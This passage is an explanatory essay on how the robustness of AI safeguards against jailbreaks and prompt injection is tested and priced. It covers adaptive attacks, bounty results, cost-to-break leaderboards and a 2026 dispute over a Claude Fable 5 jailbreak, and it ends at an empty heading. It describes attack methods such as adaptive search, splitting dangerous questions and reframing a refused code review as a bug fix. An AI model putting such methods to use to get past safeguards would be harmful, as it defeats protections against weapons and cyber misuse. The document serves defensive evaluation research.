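*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the defence being tested. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have little to gain from showing that defences fail.

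Only two of the 12 are mainly defences against jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised text to the model's instructions so that the model refuses harmful requests. Two automated attacks succeeded against it on 96% and 98% of HarmBench requests. Circuit Breakers retrains the model, and an automated attack succeeded against it every time. In the attacks that reached 98% and 100%, HarmBench's own classifier supplied part of the score that guided the search. Using the classifier this way can reward empty answers, but the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

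The remaining ten defend against prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user's wishes. Some of these defences mark or repeat the trusted instructions, and some retrain the model. Others filter incoming text or run a check that the defender means to keep secret from the attacker. Static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a retrained model called MetaSecAlign, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

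For seven of the ten, Nasr and colleagues ran the same static attack and automated search on the same models, using 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
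|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest illustration of what is wrong with static tests. The static attack failed every time even with no defence at all, so it couldn't have shown that any defence helped. The adaptive rates ran from 47% to 81%. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON tied at 0% under static attack and came out 18 points apart under adaptive attack. PIGuard held up best there, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. (With 80 cases, a gap of a few points could easily be chance.)

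People did better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a prompt-injection competition with $20,000 in prizes, without being told which defences were in place. The search had attempted scenarios matching 29 of those in the competition. For each of these, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them using up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans because it treats hundreds of people as a single attacker. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So the typical participant was probably no better than the software, and much of the advantage came from having many people with different ideas.

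Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. Their automated search had access to each filter's confidence score, which a hosted service would normally hide, and they set no tight limit on computing power. They also mostly tested one defence at a time. They say their attacks got past combinations of filters too, but a hosted service can also ban an account that repeatedly triggers its filters. The results are therefore strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, but weaker evidence about how well a closely monitored commercial service would resist attacks.

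### Is this harder than it was for images?

Researchers have something close to a standard adaptive test for image classifiers. The attacker may change each pixel slightly, commonly by at most 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the picture. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a program can calculate which small changes harm the classifier's accuracy most. Defending classifiers against these changes is still a largely unsolved problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such changes can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

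Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that robustness is harder to define and test in language models than in image classifiers. "Harmful" has no formal definition, whereas a wrong label is easy to recognise. Nobody has found a sensible limit on what an attacker may type, since any text might draw out a forbidden answer. Words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can, so automated searches for attacks are inefficient and human experts often beat them. Companies also change their hosted models without announcing it, which makes results hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues fear that the field will spend another decade without meaningful progress.

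The point about definitions is right for harm in general but weaker for a particular danger. A tester can fix a set of questions about chemical weapons, for example, and compare the answers with those of a model that has no safeguards. The tester still has to judge whether the questions represent the danger well. Success is even clearer for prompt injection, because the tester can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. Rando and colleagues accept that success there is often easy to measure.

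The point about limits partly reflects what researchers choose to study. Real attackers never had to respect the 8-level rule for pixels. It was a simplification that made results comparable, and people working on language models have mostly gone straight to the real problem instead. Rando and colleagues raise this objection themselves. But the simplification is useful for testing, because researchers can sometimes prove that no change within a limited set will fool a classifier. Nobody knows how to prove anything similar about every text a person could write.

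An attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones, so that no single answer contains the forbidden content. This is a problem for the view, held by some researchers, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. They reason that a language model only has to avoid certain content every time, whereas a classifier has to be right about every image, but this assumes that dangerous content can be recognised in individual answers.

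The evidence is strongest on the search for attacks. The automated method in *The Attacker Moves Second* missed nearly a third of the scenarios that people broke, so a safeguard that survives such a method may still be weak. (Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, so the papers aren't independent.) The claim of no progress seems too strong, though. Rando and colleagues allow that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. A developer who wants to deter most attackers has reason to value average robustness, even though it doesn't guarantee protection against the best attackers.

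### What does finding nothing prove?

Suppose testers make n attempts and every one fails. If each attempt had the same probability p of success, independently of the rest, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound with 95% confidence.

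In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest classifiers, none of which produced a universal jailbreak. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000. If the true rate were that high, another 198,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So even if every assumption holds, a clean result can't rule out that repeating the same effort would break the system.

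What counts as an attempt is also unclear. A universal jailbreak had to work on all eight questions in the test, so a single query could not be a complete attempt. Dividing the 198,000 queries by eight gives at most 24,750 complete attempts and a bound of about 1.2 in 10,000. The 198,000 figure itself depends on a judgement about which users to include. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who had joined for other reasons.

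The assumption of independence is worse. Someone attacking a model sends hundreds of variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad they all fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how alike one person's attempts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In an invented example, 200 people make 990 attempts each and ρ is 0.1. The 198,000 attempts then carry about as much information as 1,980 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.15%, a hundred times higher. The correction is rough when there are no successes, but it shows the approximate scale. People also learn as they go, so their later attempts are more dangerous than their average attempt.

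No correction of this kind accounts for attacks that nobody tried. The p in the formula is an average over the attacks that the testers thought of, with the tools and time they had. A new technique could work every time and the bound would still be correct, because it covers only attacks like those in the test.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of the filters that Anthropic trains from a written constitution. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak,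 depending on how many questions it got answered. An answer counted if an AI grader found that it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Applying the rule of three to people instead of queries gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of similar participants who would succeed, which is a much weaker bound than one based on queries.

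Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. The software developer Simon Willison objected in February 2025 to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that this calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. But the test questions varied widely in difficulty. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker may also find some of the steps elsewhere.

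Many of the best-scoring reports, however, exploited the grader. Participants drew out very long answers that scored points because of their length, or reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. One report at first seemed to have beaten all ten questions, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, though an attacker could have used the error.

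The system that survived this testing refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic then built a version that took less computing power to run, covered only chemical weapons, and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of requests when it had rules for all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic tested the chemical-weapons version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Some of those prompts were meant to get past classifiers, but nobody adapted them to these particular ones. At that point, the evidence from human attackers came only from the earlier system, which had the high refusal rate.

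#### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that was borderline universal.

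On the fifth evening, just before the system broke, the rule of three would have given a very low upper bound on the attack success rate. But attempts on day six were clearly not random draws from the same pool as attempts on day one. Participants had had time to learn, and Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, though the dates don't show whether the money made the difference. Anthropic eventually paid out $55,000.

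All four got detailed answers to all eight questions, so any of their methods would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted those answers. The universal jailbreak would have been more useful to an attacker with further questions.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

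#### The January 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar bounties on four systems, including their rebuild of the 2025 design. The top reward reached $35,000. For the two newest systems, they paid extra for especially detailed answers and gave participants practice questions with the scoring rubrics. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

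| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and no technique got all eight questions answered, though one got six or seven. That technique would arguably count as a universal jailbreak under Cunningham and colleagues' general definition, which requires answers to only a majority of the questions. The headline result of no universal jailbreaks depends on requiring all eight.

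The two-stage cascade is a more serious warning. None of the bounty participants found a technique that got all eight questions answered in the detail of an unguarded model, and 569,000 failures would put the bound at about 1 in 190,000. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to attackers like the bounty participants, which these experts were not.

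The production version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, was measured by running it in the background on a month of real traffic. This is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to what it blocks. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell there, 5% of those requests would be refused. The prototype with the 44% refusal rate was robust partly because it blocked so much, so a robustness result means little without the refusal rate.

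Stronger automated attacks followed later in 2026 and, according to CNAS, made jailbreaks easier to find again.

### What a test can support

A confirmed break proves, without any of these assumptions, that the safeguard can fail, no matter who found the break or how many attempts came before it. Without adaptive testing, most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* would still look nearly perfect, and somebody might have relied on them.

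Tests can also rank safeguards, provided the attackers make a comparable effort against each and succeed often enough for their success rates to be compared. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of prompts from their bounty and tried them on several set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding a classifier to screen requests reduced this to 2%, and adding another to screen answers reduced it to 0.5%. Participants had written the prompts to beat a system with both classifiers, so the comparison probably understates how much the classifiers help.

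A ranking based on only a few breaks is much less reliable. In Anthropic's 2026 comparison, the production version had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, while the oldest system's rate would have produced about 3.7. If the two systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the production version would happen about 15% of the time. The production version is probably better, and there are good engineering reasons to expect that, but the count alone doesn't establish it.

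Testing can support a claim about how a safeguard fares against a specified kind of attacker, but not an unqualified claim that it will hold. For the production version, the claim would be roughly that paid outsiders with query access, practice questions and the scoring rubrics spent about 1,700 hours and found one technique that worked on at least six of eight questions, but none that worked on all eight. This is useful to someone deciding whether to release a model if the attackers they worry about have similar skills and resources. It is poor evidence about how the safeguard would fare against a government laboratory, and it becomes less informative as attackers' tools improve.

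Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes a looser claim of this type. Government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. This is a sensible way to describe a clean result, but readers also need to know what access the testers had and what they would have counted as a universal jailbreak.

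A test that finds no successful attacks is more valuable when the testers are better informed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system. They also recommend that academics who propose a defence first spend time trying to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

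## Is the cost of breaking a safeguard a better measure?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If skilled people can break every safeguard, the fact that they broke a particular one doesn't help anyone choose between models. The effort they need still varies widely, so some testers now report how many expert hours a break takes or how much money it costs. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes a safe resists skilled people with specified tools.

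Suppose that each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker then needs 1/p tries on average, and the expected cost of the first success is

c / p

If each try costs 10 cents and one in 1,000 succeeds, the expected cost of a successful jailbreak is $100. An attack success rate measures only the chance that a try succeeds, but a developer can also raise the cost of each try, for instance by banning accounts so that the attacker has to keep opening new ones. The expected cost reflects both the success rate and the cost per try, so it suits layered safeguards, where several of the layers mainly make each try more expensive.

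Luck makes the cost vary widely around the average. Under this model, about 63% of attackers succeed before spending the expected cost, and almost 10% succeed before spending a tenth of it.

### Expert hours

The Institute timed how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They tested two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute attributes the increase to additional layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and to faster work by developers to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

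The two times measure somewhat different activities, however. The tester of the first system found and applied a technique that was already public, while the testers of the second had to invent one. The 10 minutes therefore depended on what other people had published as well as on the safeguard.

A single timing is also weak evidence. If the hourly chance of success is constant, one break after six hours is compatible with a true average of about 1.6 to 237 hours (a 95% interval). The break times of two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of such comparisons. So the 40-fold gap is probably real, but a gap between four hours and eight could easily be due to chance.

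The time needed to break a safeguard also varies within one model. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model's safeguards took five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute explains that some safeguards cover only one subject, and that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

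In April 2026 the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that the model carries out over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check how well the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured. The biology test took about as long, at seven hours, but this doesn't show that progress stopped, because biology has usually had stronger safeguards.

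These are times for specialists who test models in partnership with the developers. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a comparable attack. Someone without the developer's permission would also have to avoid being banned.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a price list for breaking AI safeguards in July 2026. In its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used the same set of attacks to search for universal jailbreaks of four leading models.

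Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

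They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose answers have little legitimate use, and the rest are less technical but plainly malicious.

Sending every request with every combination would have cost too much, so the test had three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and went on if it succeeded on at least four.
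2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the domain. One that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage seldom discards a good attack. A combination that succeeds on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding the first, by domain |
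|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | over $14,200 |

The last column leaves out biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models.

#### Two ways to calculate the price

The average in the fourth column is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By the c/p formula, the search of Grok 4.5 cost about $3.65 per combination and 6.3% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks, so the average is $58.

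An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, though, and 63 successes may be variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also model a thrifty attacker, who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the others on about 100 requests and stops at the first that reaches 75%. In outline, the cost is

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before a success

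with an adjustment that treats near-duplicates as less than separate successes. An attacker who skips the quick check and tests every combination in full pays much more, $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stays the same under every variation that Timm and colleagues tried.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), used the averages for its headlines. It put Grok 4.5 at $58 overall and $24 in its weakest domain, cyber, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300. By the thrifty-attacker estimate, Gemini costs more than $300 in every domain, and cyber goes from the cheapest of Grok's four vulnerable domains to the most expensive, at $206. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks resemble each other, which lowers the average without making the first one easier to find. The choice of method matters for comparing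 domains, but much less for the main finding, since even a few hundred dollars is little money.

The post also describes the $58 attack as drawing harmful information from every domain tested, which doesn't fit the technical report's result for biology.

#### What the $14,200 means

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 is a statistical bound rather than a measured cost. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate what the first jailbreak would cost if a search like theirs found an average of three jailbreaks.

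The bound is the same $14,200 in all 12 cases where the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. It depends on how much searching FAR.AI did, so it can't show whether Fable 5's safeguards are stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's, or whether either model's are stronger than Grok's biology safeguards. The bound also applies to the average cost, although Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 7% of attackers would succeed within their first $1,000.

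FAR.AI says costs vary "over a hundredfold," comparing this bound with the $58 average. With the thrifty-attacker estimate for both models, the gap is at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain.

#### Is biology really safer?

Another measurement by Timm and colleagues supports the biology result. They sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each service rejected them before the model began to answer. Grok 4.5's service rejected more than 80% of the biology requests and none of the cyber requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejected at least 97% in biology and none in cyber. Both companies seem to have put a filter where they expected the worst harm and relied largely on the model's training in other domains. Fable 5's service rejected every request in all five domains.

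The grader's errors may also have hidden some biology jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, it missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The grader probably misses a smaller share of successes when an attack is strong, because some explosives jailbreaks still passed despite a 27% miss rate there. Ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. So Grok's biology safeguards probably improved, but the absence of any universal jailbreak is less certain than the table suggests.

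The same doubt applies less to the two models with no breaks. People read 100 attempted attacks on each of two earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successes that the grader had missed.

### The jailbreaks this search didn't find

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, the week before FAR.AI tested it. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report. The testers had extensive grey-box access, meaning they knew more about the system than an ordinary user would. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and didn't seem to make the model less capable.

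OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them before release, so FAR.AI tested a stronger system than the one the Institute broke. But the Institute expected further testing to reveal similar methods. In a second case, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, although the Institute had found one in six hours.

The main reason for the difference is that FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its answers, because these cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

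FAR.AI's $14,200 bound holds only for someone who searches as FAR.AI did. A well-informed specialist may have a much cheaper route, since ten hours of work at an assumed $200 an hour comes to $2,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a far larger search than FAR.AI's, with more than 700,000 hours of GPU time spent looking for universal jailbreaks automatically. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound.

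### How can Grok 4.5 comply only 0.73% of the time?

xAI, the developer of Grok 4.5, reports a very different result. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says the model complied with 0.73% of the harmful prompts in a jailbreak test and concludes that it "stays robust". The card describes the attacks as broad and continuously updated but doesn't list them or say how many there were.

Both results can be correct. The 0.73% is an average over attacks that xAI chose, and the average can be low even when one attack works on most requests. FAR.AI looked for such attacks.

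xAI's next report shows how much the choice of attacks matters. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), compliance on the standard jailbreak test fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, the public test by Souly and colleagues, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The newer model is much more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second.

### Do the public rankings agree?

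Several other organisations publish comparisons, but most don't measure cost. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that one attempted jailbreak succeeds. In the results for November 2026, lower figures are better:

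| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Under the simple model, a chemical request would take about 71 attempts to succeed on GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 on Gemini 4 Neon. These counts are for a single break, which may yield only a narrow jailbreak, so they aren't comparable with FAR.AI's price for a universal one. They will also be wrong if some requests are much harder than others.

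Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on December 1. The Index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Its score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Counting the answers fills a gap in the other measures, since a model that refused everything would come top of FAR.AI's list. The Index tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate classifiers, as an attacker could. Readers can't tell from the combined score how robust a model is to jailbreaks alone.

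MLCommons, the industry consortium, chose yet another quantity for an early version of its benchmark. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls it the Resilience Gap:

gap = (share of safe answers without an attack) − (share of safe answers under attack)

The gap is useful for showing how much the attacks reduce the share of safe answers, but it is a poor way to rank models by itself. A model that drops from 99% safe answers to 85% has a gap of 14 points, while one that drops from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5 points but is far less safe under attack. The attacks are public, so the measure, like FAR.AI's, does not cover new methods. MLCommons later released a classification of single-turn attacks to make coverage easier to check, and said the release was not a benchmark.

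The rankings agree most at the top and bottom. In July 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 on an index where higher is better (F5 Labs, 2026). This fits FAR.AI's results for the two developers. Gray Swan's figures, like FAR.AI's, put OpenAI's models ahead of Google's, although both companies had released new models by then.

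The sources agree less on the rest. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* placed GPT-5.5 well down the list in May, with a score of 65.35, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of it. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks, the same model gave no harmful answers to 72 biology requests. The two sets of requests differ, and SecureBio tested the model during an earlier, limited release.

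xAI's cyber test even reverses FAR.AI's order. It measures how often a model helps with harmful or dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses). Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. The likely explanation is that xAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately allow some security work that xAI counts as a failure. A model can be generous with borderline requests and still be hard to jailbreak for the worst ones. A buyer therefore needs to know which of the two a ranking measures.

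### Whose cost, and for how long?

FAR.AI's own data show how much the price depends on skill. An attacker choosing combinations at random would try an average of about 16 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and 56 to find one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's combinations, the averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2, even though the expert hadn't tuned them to either model. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its software, so its price excludes the work of building it.

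Gray Swan's November competition shows a similar spread among people. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 (about a quarter) broke at least one model. Together they produced 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. Anyone who publishes a cost should therefore state the type of attacker it applies to, and ideally give separate figures for a novice and a specialist.

The price of finding a jailbreak is also not the price of using one. If discovery costs F and each later user pays u to apply the method, then n users who share it pay an average of

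F/n + u

If 100 people share a jailbreak that cost $206 to find, it costs them about $2 each, plus the price of their queries. Software that automates the search similarly lowers the cost per person, because someone has to develop it only once.

Attackers have to do more work when developers repair their safeguards. Suppose an attacker's project takes six months and each new jailbreak takes seven hours to find. If the developer detects and blocks each jailbreak after three weeks, the attacker needs about nine of them, or 63 hours of work. If the developer does so within a day, the attacker needs about 180, or more than 1,200 hours. The example assumes later jailbreaks are no easier to find than the first, but it shows why the time to break a safeguard is much more informative when reported with the time to repair it.

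A model passes FAR.AI's test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, if none of the tested techniques, or easily discovered combinations of them, can reliably get it to help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already block with publicly described methods.

A government could reasonably make the standard a condition for buying a model, as FAR.AI suggests. The test will become less informative if developers train against its 67 known techniques without improving their safeguards more generally, so FAR.AI plans to revise it and has kept some attacks private.

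Making one model expensive to break also protects people only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities, xAI reports 80.4% for Grok 4.5 without its safeguards and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can't break GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore get nearly as much help with that kind of work by paying a few hundred dollars to break Grok 4.5.

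## How severe is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

Safety researchers use the word uplift for what an attacker can do with a model's help that they couldn't do with other available tools. A jailbreak that takes little effort may give a lot of uplift, even if one that takes much more effort gives none. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and Claude Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks as a result.

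### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable to the public but gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

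On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both products, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

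The order was an export control, a type of rule that normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other AI companies to consider whether they now needed controls based on their users' nationality.

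Security professionals objected quickly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

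### What had the researchers found?

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion of the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they presented the task as fixing the code. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several steps.

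In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had written a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that such code was the main worry.

Moussouris's test scripts and Amazon's proofs of concept may well be the same thing. A script that triggers a flaw lets a defender check that a repair has worked, but it also lets an attacker confirm that an unrepaired copy is vulnerable.

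### How serious was it?

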